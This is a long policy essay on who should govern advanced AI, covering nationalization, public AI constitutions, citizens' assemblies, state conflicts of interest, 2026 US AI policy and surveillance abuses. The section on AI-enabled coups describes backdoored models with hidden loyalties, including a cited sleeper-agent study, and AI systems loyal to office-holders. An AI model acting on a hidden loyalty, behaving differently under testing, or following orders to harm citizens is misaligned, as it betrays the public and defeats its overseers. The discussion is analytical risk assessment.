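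Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* describes how the government could take control of AI companies. A president could declare AI essential to national security and make the Pentagon a priority customer. When the companies ran short of money, officials could offer them contracts at prices so low that they nearly amount to confiscation, or put them into receivership.

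The essay acknowledges that the law may not allow outright nationalization. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry, and a year later Congress declined to renew the part of the Act that let presidents requisition property. The US Constitution also requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The essay suggests relying on judges' reluctance to question national-security claims, threatening to add justices to the Supreme Court, and adding them if the threat fails.

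This method undermines Ackerman's purpose. He wants to take AI from a few unaccountable men, but if a president seized it by declaration and intimidated judges upheld the seizure, one man with fewer checks on him would control it. The next president would inherit the companies and the precedent. A seizure under a new statute, with compensation that a court could review, would fit Ackerman's democratic argument much better, though it would cost more and take longer.

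### Ownership without democracy

Some socialists think their allies expect too much from public ownership. Jacobin calls it "pure fantasy" to assume that state control would make AI follow the popular will, and notes that Trump also wants the government to own shares. State ownership does not guarantee democratic control. If Beijing bought every Chinese AI developer, Chinese citizens would have no more say over AI than they do now.

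Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI is a weapon designed to cheapen labour and concentrate power, whoever owns it. That claim is too sweeping, since a public laboratory could train a model to find new antibiotics. But a ministry that needed to cut costs might replace its clerks as readily as a private employer would.

*Don't Just Nationalize AI* proposes starting from whom AI affects and how deeply, rather than leaving control to executives or elected officials. This works well for some decisions, such as how a hospital uses AI, where nurses have a much stronger claim to a say than strangers in another city. It works less well for the risk of an engineered pandemic, which threatens nearly everyone. For that decision, Christiano's equal say for every citizen seems a better rule than extra votes for any one group.

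### A constitution for AI

In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the law professor Gilad Abiri proposes that citizens write the principles that every frontier model must follow. Anthropic already trains its models on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution, by rewarding answers that fit the principles and penalising those that don't. Abiri thinks published principles help people understand and debate what a model is meant to do. But he thinks principles chosen by a company lack the authority of rules that a political community gives itself. He sees the same problem with Facebook's Oversight Board, which imitates a court but takes its authority from Facebook.

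Abiri's process for writing a public constitution has four stages:

1. Schools, workshops and public campaigns teach people about AI and what such a constitution could do.
2. The public contributes ideas and concerns through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations.
3. A smaller group of experts, policymakers and stakeholder representatives drafts the text, largely in private so that its members can compromise.
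4. The public debates the draft, and a referendum or an elected body ratifies it.

An AI court would then apply the constitution to particular cases. Suppose it forbade discrimination, and a lending system refused qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than similar white applicants. The court could rule against the system, and developers would add the case to the training material for later models. The government could enforce the scheme with fines or by shielding compliant companies from some lawsuits. Independent auditors would test the models.

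Abiri doesn't think developers can constantly retrain models already in use, so the court could do less about them. A successful case might improve only the next model.

Abiri's third stage is also a weak point. Developers know the most about training, so they would probably heavily influence the private drafting. Citizens in a referendum could only accept or reject the whole text. Ratification might still stop the worst drafts, especially if the drafters had to publish their reasons for rejecting popular proposals.

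A majority could also use the constitution to control what models say about politics or religion. In the United States, a court might treat compulsory principles as compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Abiri contrasts this with a reading of the amendment that allows the state to act to improve public debate, and he leaves the question open. A narrower constitution, limited to matters such as discrimination and weapons, would be less open to this objection.

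Even a perfect constitution would govern only how a model behaves. The companies would still make many other decisions, including whether to build a more powerful model and who could order a model's safeguards removed.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly could take up those wider questions. Organisers choose perhaps 100 people by lottery, usually adjusting the draw to match the population in age, sex, region and education. The members hear from experts and advocates, deliberate over several weekends and vote on recommendations. Most aren't seeking elected office or a job at an AI developer, so they have less reason than legislators to please the industry.

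The mandate largely determines what an assembly can achieve. An assembly asked "What should we do about AI?" would probably produce a list of good intentions. It could give a useful answer if asked whether developers should wait 60 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. It could also consider how much worse a pandemic would be than a dictatorship.

A lottery gives people an equal chance of taking part, which isn't the same as an equal say. With 100 seats and about 260 million American adults, each person's chance of being selected would be roughly one in 2.6 million. Those not selected would have to accept the judgement of people they hadn't chosen and couldn't remove. Whoever picked the experts could also influence the result.

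An assembly can't enforce its recommendations either. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly recommended in 2017 that the country liberalise its abortion law, but the constitution changed only after parliament called a referendum and voters approved the change in 2018. An assembly on AI would need a legislature to act on its advice and an agency to enforce the result. Legislators could promise beforehand to vote on each recommendation within a fixed time and explain any they reject. The assembly would then supply some of the public judgement that an expert agency lacks, while voters could still remove the people who made the law.

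### What trust can show

Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief that someone is using power rightfully, so his claim that public drafting would make AI more legitimate is partly a claim about public acceptance. Surveys of whom people trust to control AI can test that claim. If people trusted an assembly more than a ministry, they might be more willing to accept its advice on a rule that disadvantaged them, which would give officials a practical reason to use an assembly.

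Survey answers about trust in government are hard to interpret. A respondent who says she trusts "the government" with AI may be thinking of the president, a safety agency or the courts, and her answer may change after an election. Comparisons between countries are harder still. High trust under an authoritarian government could reflect good regulation, but it could also mean that people are afraid to criticise the government or that censorship has kept them from hearing about its failures.

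A pollster can reduce the first problem by naming the body and the power. Legislators would learn more from asking "Should a federal agency be able to delay a model's release for 60 days, if the company can appeal to a court?" than from asking about trust in government. A majority for "yes" would suggest that the public might support such a law, but legislators would still have to show that the agency deserved the power.

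## Does strategic self-interest disqualify governments as overseers?

An agency that voters trusted to delay dangerous models would still belong to a state that competes with others. If its officials believe a rival will gain power over them by building transformative AI first, they have a reason to let their own developers take risks. They would then be judging the dangers of a race they want to win. Critics of state control think the legal maxim that nobody should be a judge in their own case rules governments out as overseers of AI.

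### A state's share of a worldwide risk

A self-interested state may approve a dangerous training run when most of the potential harm would fall on other countries. Suppose a run would give the state an advantage worth 15 units but carries a 5% chance of a worldwide disaster causing 1,000 units of harm, 200 of them to the state's own people. The state's expected loss is 5% of 200, or 10 units, which is less than the 15 it gains, so it approves the run. The expected loss for the whole world is 5% of 1,000, or 50 units.

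Officials in this example could publish an honest, accurate estimate of the risk, defend it in court and still approve the run, because they ignore the 40 units of expected loss that fall on foreigners. The state would refuse only if the risk were above 7.5%, where its own expected loss passes 15, while someone who counted everyone's losses would refuse above 1.5%. If the risk were between those two figures, a competent and truthful government would approve a run that is bad for the world.

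The gap depends on who else benefits. If the model would also produce medicines worth more than 35 units to people abroad, a 5% risk would be worth taking for the world as a whole. If the advantage were power over a rival, the world would gain less than 15 units, because the rival would lose much of what the state gained.

A company's conflict of interest is usually worse. Suppose the developer would gain the same 15 but bear only 1% of the disaster's cost, since it can't lose more than it owns. Its expected loss would be 0.5 at a 5% risk and only 5 at a 50% risk, so it would want to go ahead in both cases. A self-interested state overseeing this company would block every run with a risk above 7.5%. It would be a much better judge than the developer, though still a bad one for smaller risks.

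This assumes that officials estimate the risk correctly. People who want something often persuade themselves that it is safe. If the true risk were 8% and eager officials put it at 5%, they would approve a run that was bad even for their own country.

### How a rival changes the choice

Now suppose everyone agrees that the risk is 8%. The state's expected loss from the run is 16, so without a rival it would refuse the run. But suppose a rival state could carry out a similar run, and the first state would lose 20 if it fell behind. The table shows the first state's expected result in each case. Each run by either side adds 16 to its expected loss, because a disaster would hurt it whoever caused it.

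| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −36 |
| State goes ahead | −1 | −32 |

If only the rival goes ahead, the state loses 20 by falling behind and 16 from the risk. If both go ahead, neither gets a lead, but the state bears the risk of two runs.

The state therefore does best by copying its rival. It can't be sure what the rival will do, so with these numbers it will go ahead if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that the rival will. Two states that reasoned this way could both go ahead and end up at −32, although each would have preferred that both stop. The expected loss to the world would be 160.

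At an 8% risk, neither state would gain by breaking an agreement to stop, so each would mainly need good evidence that the other was keeping it. At 5%, a state that went ahead alone would still gain a net 5, so an agreement would need penalties as well as inspections.

Estimates of the rival's plans matter as much as estimates of the danger. Intelligence agencies hold most of the evidence about those plans, and citizens can rarely check it. An official who wants to race can make racing look prudent by putting the chance that the rival will go ahead at 30% instead of 10%.

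### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States once gave a single agency the job of both promoting and regulating a dangerous technology. The Atomic Energy Commission was already making the country's nuclear weapons when the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required it to encourage private nuclear power, license reactors and protect the public. Its officials were in a hurry partly for strategic reasons, since they feared the Soviet Union or Britain would win prestige by developing civilian nuclear power first.

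In 1956 a company wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission's own safety advisers reported that they had too little evidence to be confident it could run safely there. The commissioners granted the construction permit anyway and withheld the advisers' report. Ten years later some of the reactor's fuel melted, although the accident did not harm the public.

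Researchers working for the US Atomic Energy Commission found in the mid-1960s that a severe reactor accident could do far more damage than an official study had estimated in 1957. The commission did not release their work until 1973. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in *Calvert Cliffs* that the commission's narrow reading of its duties under the National Environmental Policy Act "makes a mockery of the Act". At public hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the commission's own laboratories said they doubted that the emergency cooling systems it had accepted would work.

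The unpublished reports are strong evidence of a conflict of interest, because an agency with two jobs withheld safety findings that would have made one of them harder. These episodes do not prove that the commissioners knowingly put reactors ahead of lives. Many of them believed that the plants were safe, and no member of the public died in an accident at an American nuclear power plant in those years.

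The commission had tried a mild remedy in 1961, when it put its regulatory staff under a separate director, but he still answered to the commissioners, who went on promoting reactors. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission, giving licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and weapons to the Energy Research and Development Administration. Congress acted partly for safety and partly because the oil crisis had made it want a stronger energy research agency.

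After the split, the regulators who licensed reactors no longer had a duty to develop them. In March 1979 they ordered five plants to shut because engineers had made errors in calculating whether the pipes could withstand an earthquake. Later that month a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission on the accident found that the regulators were still preoccupied with licensing plants and that some of the old agency's promotional outlook had survived. Many of the regulators had come from that agency, and the new statute did not immediately change their habits.

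Congress also left the weapons plants out of the split, although the state's strategic interest was greatest there. From 1977 the Department of Energy both ran the plants and largely judged their safety. In 1989 federal agents raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, to investigate environmental crimes. Congress had created an outside safety board for the plants the year before, but it could only make recommendations.

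### Exemptions for military and security uses

Lawmakers have treated AI in much the same way. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved, so the exemption can benefit private contractors as well as armies and spy agencies.

Suppose a police force wants to use live facial recognition on a crowd. The Act forbids this except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack, and the police normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority. An intelligence service that used the same software exclusively for national security would face none of these limits under the Act. If the service lent its software to the police for ordinary crime, the Act would apply to how the police used it.

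The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened an AI treaty for signature in 2024. Article 3 of the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* excludes national defence. Governments also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, on the understanding that they still follow international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. This condition is better than an unconditional exemption, but it mostly restates duties governments already have.

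Governments have some good reasons for these exemptions. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and an army that published how its systems worked would help its enemies. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights also still apply. But mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are among the easiest ways for a government to abuse AI, and AI-specific laws cover them least. The officials who want to use an exemption are also usually the first to decide whether their case counts as national security.

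### Executive Order 14409

American policy in 2026 shows how one government weighed the race against its risks. On 21 May, President Trump called off the signing of an AI order because he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, by the newsletter writer binarybreakaway (2026). He signed Executive Order 14409 twelve days later. It asked developers for about a month of access to advanced models before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The race probably influenced the change, although officials may also have thought a month was enough.

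One stated aim of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is to enhance America's "global AI dominance". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Because the tests concern only cyber abilities, being able to help someone make a pathogen would not make a model covered. The voluntary 30-day access applies only to covered models, and officials also help to select the trusted partners who get them early. The order creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

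The NSA has its own conflict of interest because it breaks into foreign computer networks as well as protecting American ones. If a model found an unknown flaw in widely used software, the agency might want to exploit it before anyone repaired it. The order partly addresses this by setting up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate repairs. It also requires rules on how officials may use their access to models.

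The public can't judge those rules because the administration has not published the framework that contains them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. The largest developers had discussed frontier regulation with officials at the White House that week. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework. Officials have a good reason to keep the cyber tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them. It is harder to see why the general terms of access should be secret too.

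### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September leaves most of the oversight to the six companies that signed it. Under the terms quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor will assess both, and a committee of the company's board will receive the reports.

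Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the audit reports or can punish a company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signatories do accept that turning the steps into law may make sense as the technology develops.

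The companies have since met with officials and agreed to announce by 31 December how they would stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These deadlines will make it easier to notice if a company does nothing. But the reported commitments do not include showing the audit results to officials or the public, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether the controls work.

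On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump said the group would ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI and would protect the interests of all Americans (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). According to a CNN report carried by WSVN, *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), he has made clear that he cares more about outpacing China and keeping AI's economic gains than about the public's worries. Clayton has said that "The risk of not being first is high" (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*).

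*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day mandate. The mandate ends on 12 February 2027 unless Wiles extends it. At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who has talked of using export controls on uncooperative companies, will build the system for developers to report security failures, according to Stan.

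The charter is broader than Trump's announcement suggests. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian report based on a copy of the charter that Politico obtained, says the Force must study threats to civil liberties as well as the consequences of too much regulation. The Force will also consider whether the law should require developers to report security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a requirement would improve on the Accord. But Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the Force lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress.

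In the invented example, the conflict of interest is inside the Force. Clayton's agencies estimate how close China is to overtaking American developers, and he also leads the group that will advise the president on how much risk to accept. He may give honest advice on both, but an official who thinks coming second is very dangerous has a reason to accept a higher risk of disaster. Clayton's group also answers to a president who puts the race first.

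### Self-interest as a reason for restraint

States also restrain dangerous technologies out of self-interest. In the first example, the state refused any risk above 7.5% even though it didn't care about foreigners. The United States and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests in 1963 and signed a treaty in 1968 against the spread of nuclear weapons. They were still rivals, but each wanted fewer nuclear-armed states.

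Biological weapons are a less encouraging case. President Nixon gave them up in 1969, partly because cheap weapons of mass destruction would help weaker countries threaten the United States. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly expanded its own programme, and the treaty had no inspectors who could have discovered this.

The June order against Anthropic shows that a government intent on leading the race will sometimes restrain one of its own companies. Commerce officials issued it only ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing. But they were trying to keep foreigners away from the models, and they did not tell Anthropic to stop developing them. A state that wants to stay ahead would be expected to impose that kind of restraint.

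Security officials also have knowledge that a safety regulator would need. An agency that tracks foreign hackers, for example, is likely to know more than an AI developer about who is trying to steal the developer's models. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective but that safety and public trust also require working with the government.

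### Leicht's case for shaping security control

In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht thinks security agencies will move to control AI whether or not anyone approves. States once disarmed warlords and aristocrats, and they have since taken control of new weapons from tanks to missiles. He expects them to do the same with AI because developers can't give officials the assurances they want. If an intelligence official asks whether someone could bypass a model's safeguards, an honest developer can only say that it is unlikely or would take time. A developer that lets anyone download its model can't even say that, because users can train the safeguards out.

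Leicht also expects this control to last. States failed to suppress encryption in the "Crypto Wars", but he thinks that code was unusually hard to contain. AI depends on large data centres and huge investments, which governments can find and pressure. A state that controlled the best models could also use them to monitor chips and other developers, and keep everyone else behind.

He does not conclude that governments deserve trust. He warns that if people trust them blindly, AI could end up controlled by the intelligence agencies or by "capricious political appointees". He wants to use the demand for security to spread power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and outside bodies.

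Even if officials do take control, as Leicht predicts, that would not make their control legitimate. His forecast could be wrong, since the White House has so far let developers police themselves under the Accord. But his advice is useful even if security control is only likely, because it is easier to divide a power before one agency has it.

The main difficulty is that officials with strong reasons to gather power have equally strong reasons not to share it. Hume would answer that other people in government want power too. Legislators may insist on a role in controlling AI because they don't want to leave something so important to the president.

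Sharing power works as a check only if the bodies that share it want different things. Congress supervised the Atomic Energy Commission through a powerful joint committee, but many of the committee's members were at least as eager for nuclear power as the commissioners. A committee on AI whose members mainly wanted to beat China would be no better at checking the Super Intelligence Force.

### When a divided role is enough

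A government can have a stake in a decision and still be fit to oversee it. When officials test whether a model can help make a virus, their interests mostly match the public's, because they don't want their own citizens to die in a pandemic. For that work, the evaluators' skill matters more than whether their government is competing in AI.

Dividing oversight makes sense when officials have knowledge the public needs but also a motive to misuse it. The NSA may be the best judge of whether a model can break into a power grid, so it could keep testing for that ability while a civilian agency decides whether the developer can release the model. Intelligence agencies could keep estimating China's progress if legislators and outside experts with security clearances could examine the estimate before a president used it to justify taking a risk.

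Self-interest disqualifies a government as the final judge of a risky step when it would gain from that step, other people would bear most of the losses, and nobody independent could examine the evidence or stop the step in time. A president who approved his own secret project to beat a rival would be in this position. So would a one-party state whose regulators, developers and courts all answered to the same leaders. Either might be right that a particular training run was worth the risk, but nobody else would have good reason to trust that judgment.

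But dividing the role within one country solves only part of the problem. An independent American regulator might estimate the risk more honestly than the president's advisers. But if its mandate was to weigh American gains against American losses, it would still approve every risk up to 7.5% in the first example. To bring that limit closer to 1.5%, Congress would have to tell the regulator to count foreign losses too, or other countries would need some say in the decision.

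## How likely is abuse by those who control the technology?

Even if a regulator gave full weight to foreign losses, its government could still use AI against its own citizens. Officials in democracies have long committed small abuses, such as searching a database for a political opponent's messages. The most extreme abuse would be a president or company head using AI to take over the country. Nobody has done that, so any estimate of its likelihood has to start with what has stopped people from seizing power without AI.

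### Orders that people can refuse

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to break down the doors and drag the legislators out, and that he had not obeyed. Within hours, 190 legislators voted to end martial law, and Yoon complied.

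Refusing orders often fails to prevent abuse. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government court-martialled him and sent other units, which killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. Refusal works best when many people join in, or when the ruler can't replace those who refuse in time.

A ruler whose drones, police files and ministries ran on obedient AI systems would have far fewer people to persuade and fewer to keep quiet. Suppose a plot needs the knowing help of 500 people, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If AI cuts the number of people to ten, that chance rises to about 90%.

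Soldiers tend to join a coup they expect to succeed and avoid one they expect to fail, so 500 people might all stay silent more often than they would if each decided independently. But needing fewer accomplices helps the plotters in either case.

Ordinary workers have had similar leverage over governments. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites researchers who argue that factory employment made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, which favoured democracy. A general strike is a serious threat to a government that needs workers to run the railways and pay taxes, but it would be a much weaker threat if machines did most of the work.

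### Three risk factors

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought identify three things that would make it easier for a small group to seize power with AI: AI systems loyal to office-holders, systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the best systems.

An army might replace many of its soldiers with AI systems that obey whoever is at the top of the chain of command. American soldiers swear an oath to the Constitution and must disobey plainly criminal orders. A system trained only to follow the commander-in-chief would fire on a crowd or arrest a judge if ordered to. This danger is worse under state control because the state already has the army, and officials could introduce such systems openly in the name of efficiency. A chief executive could train his company's AI staff to obey him over the board, but he would still need to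 acquire weapons.

A model's loyalties can also be secret. Someone with access to its training could make it behave lawfully in every test but serve that person's interests when it mattered. Researchers at Anthropic demonstrated part of this in 2024, when they trained models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Helping someone take over a country would be far more complicated than reacting to a date. But if AI systems come to build their own successors, they might pass a hidden loyalty on to models that the person who planted it never worked on.

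Private control makes hidden loyalties more dangerous if a government buys its military AI from one developer and can't examine how that developer trained it. A president with no wish to seize power could then deploy an army that secretly obeyed its supplier. Building the systems in a state laboratory would remove the private supplier, but the laboratory's own staff could still plant a loyalty. If the laboratory were classified, most of the outsiders who might find that loyalty would have no access.

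A small group with exclusive access to the most capable systems could run many thousands of copies of a model to plan a coup, design weapons and break into computers, while everyone who might resist had only older models. Developers already have some exclusive access, since their staff can use a new model before the public does. A few months' lead would matter much more if models were improving very quickly.

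The problem of exclusive access would probably be worst in a single state project. A government could merge the leading laboratories, classify the result and forbid anyone else to build a system as capable. Even the usual precautions against theft would limit how many people knew what the system could do. Such a project would also have no government above it to restrain it, as a private developer does.

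Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025) covers three routes to power. Plotters could subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own armed force, or elected leaders could use AI to dismantle the checks on them. Only people who already govern can take the last route, and it may be the hardest to recognise because each step can look legal.

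All of this reasoning is about systems that don't yet exist. It depends on AI becoming good enough to replace the people whose help a coup now requires, and on a government or company using it for that purpose without effective safeguards.

### Too strong or too weak

Bullock and colleagues consider the dangers of both an overly powerful state and a weak one. They borrow the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to resist the state. A state that becomes too powerful is called a despotic Leviathan, after Hobbes's name for the sovereign, and one too weak to keep order or protect rights is called an absent Leviathan. The corridor is narrow because officials and private groups both keep trying to gain power, and a new technology can suddenly help one side.

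AGI could lead to despotism by making it easy to watch people. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police usually ignore this in human drivers, but it led to a safety recall in 2022 because regulators could see that every car did it. A government that could see every minor offence by every citizen might punish them all. Worse, it might prosecute only its critics, who would have no defence because they had broken the law.

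Government clerks and inspectors now use their own judgment in thousands of small decisions, and some bend a harsh rule or object to an unlawful one. If one AGI system made these decisions for them, the few people who controlled it would control every one of those decisions. Citizens might also let AI "digital twins" vote or comment on policy for them, and anyone who could tamper with the twins could fake public support.

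People might instead adopt AGI faster than their government does. Bullock and colleagues expect some would use it to build financial structures and false identities that officials couldn't untangle. Others could use it to manipulate elections or organise an insurrection. Officials might also lose track of what was happening simply because billions of AI agents were doing business for their owners.

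This framework usefully shows that weakening the state is not automatically safe, but it gives no estimate of which danger is more likely. The image of a corridor can also mislead, because a state can have both problems at once. A government might read every dissident's messages and still be unable to stop criminals from shutting down its hospitals' computers.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

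The best statistical evidence that AI helps a government control its people comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used news reports to count 9,267 episodes of unrest there between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost 3 million government contracts and found 28,023 between public security bodies, such as local police, and companies that make facial-recognition AI.

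The economists first asked whether unrest led the police to buy more of the technology. They compared each prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure usually varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Police in a fast-growing city might have bought more anyway, so the economists also looked only at unrest they could predict from the weather. A thunderstorm may affect whether people protest, but it shouldn't otherwise make the police want cameras. This method gave a larger estimate of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

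Police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, which made it harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied weather that usually goes with more unrest. Where police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI, such weather raised unrest by about a quarter less. Facial-recognition AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which suggests that the reduction came from its use in policing. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a margin of error from almost no reduction to about half.

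Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later and assigned more of their recruits to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is early evidence that AI can reduce the number of people a government needs to control protest, though the departments still needed people to use the results.

Repression also helped the industry. Companies that won security contracts after local unrest produced about 49% more software within two years, including products for private customers, and became more likely to export. A government that buys AI to suppress protest may therefore help fund better AI, which it can use for the same purpose.

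Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. They relied on news reports, which censors might have influenced, but they found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. Because the Communist Party already ruled China when the study began, the results bear on how a regime keeps power, and much less on how someone might seize it in a democracy.

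### What American agencies did in secret

Democratic governments have abused surveillance without AI. In 1975 and 1976, a US Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies and found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters between 1953 and 1973. The NSA had obtained millions of private telegrams from 1947 to 1975 under a secret arrangement with three telegraph companies. The FBI had at one point listed at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. It had also tried to destroy Martin Luther King Jr. as a civil rights leader, and had sent him an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

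Presidents of both parties used these programmes, and elections did not end them because voters didn't know they existed. The public learned of some only after burglars stole files from an FBI office in 1971 and journalists investigated the CIA. Congress then set up permanent intelligence committees and passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which created a special court to approve national-security wiretaps. These were real reforms, but they came only after the NSA had collected telegrams for 28 years.

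CIA staff had to open and photograph the letters by hand, roughly 12,000 a year. Today a language model could probably read that many in an afternoon.

### Improper searches under Section 702

The FBI's use of Section 702 is a more recent test of whether oversight works. This section, added to the 1978 Act in 2008, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. Americans' messages to those foreigners are collected too. FBI staff may search the collection for an American's name only if they have specific facts suggesting the search will find foreign intelligence.

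The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) reports that department lawyers noticed a sharp rise in improper searches from about 2016. In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's practice violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches. The FBI changed its systems in 2019 to make staff write down their reasons for searching, but serious violations continued in 2020 and 2021.

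According to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*, FBI staff ran more than 70,000 improper searches in March 2017 for security checks on people who needed access to FBI buildings. Improper searches peaked at more than 278,000 between late 2020 and early 2021. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, which argues for reform, says the targets of baseless or improper searches included protesters, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a political campaign. Another target was a state judge who had reported a police chief for civil rights violations.

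Most violations were probably not political. According to the inspector general's review, many came from staff who had misunderstood the rules, and many were part of "batch jobs", in which a user searches for a long list of terms at once, so a single mistake could produce thousands of improper searches. The same feature would let one dishonest employee search for thousands of people without a colleague's help.

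The FBI tightened its rules again from 2021, and Congress wrote many of the changes into law in April 2024. Staff now need a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before searching for an American, political appointees may not help approve certain sensitive searches, and the Justice Department must audit every search the FBI identifies as concerning an American. The Record gives the search totals for 2022 and 2023, and Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) takes later totals from an FBI letter to Congress.

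| Year | Reported FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The number of FBI searches for Americans under Section 702 fell by 87% between 2023 and 2025, although it rose in 2025. Compliance also seems to have improved. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reports that 98.6% of these searches followed the rules, and the government's fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) puts the rate at 98.9%. At those rates, the 7,413 searches in 2025 would include roughly 80 to 100 improper ones.

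But these figures cover only the searches that the FBI recorded. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that for one search method the FBI had skipped the legal approvals and kept no record of its reasons. Just Security argues that the true total and rate of compliance are unknown because nobody tracked or audited those searches. They seem to involve tools that filter the data for particular people. In May, The American Prospect (2026) reported that the surveillance court, in an opinion that was still classified, had ordered the agencies to re-engineer their filter tools to comply with the rules.

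AI could make this gap much wider. The statute defines a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve information from the collection. If a model read every message and gave an agent a list of people worth investigating, government lawyers might argue that nobody had made a query. The reported number of queries could then fall to zero while the surveillance became far more thorough.

### AI surveillance in 2025 and 2026

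Governments already use AI to decide whom to investigate. In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department was starting "Catch and Revoke", a programme that would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. In September, a federal judge in Boston ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. The ruling concerned the wider policy, not the software, but it shows that governments could use such software to target people for protected speech.

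In June 2025 the technology site 404 Media revealed that immigration officers were using a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people by pointing it at their faces. Representative Bennie Thompson later said officials had told legislators that an officer could trust the app's match over a birth certificate. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published a list of its AI systems that included the app. Checking someone's immigration status is a lawful task, so using AI for it isn't abuse in itself, but it becomes much more worrying if a citizen can't correct a mistaken match.

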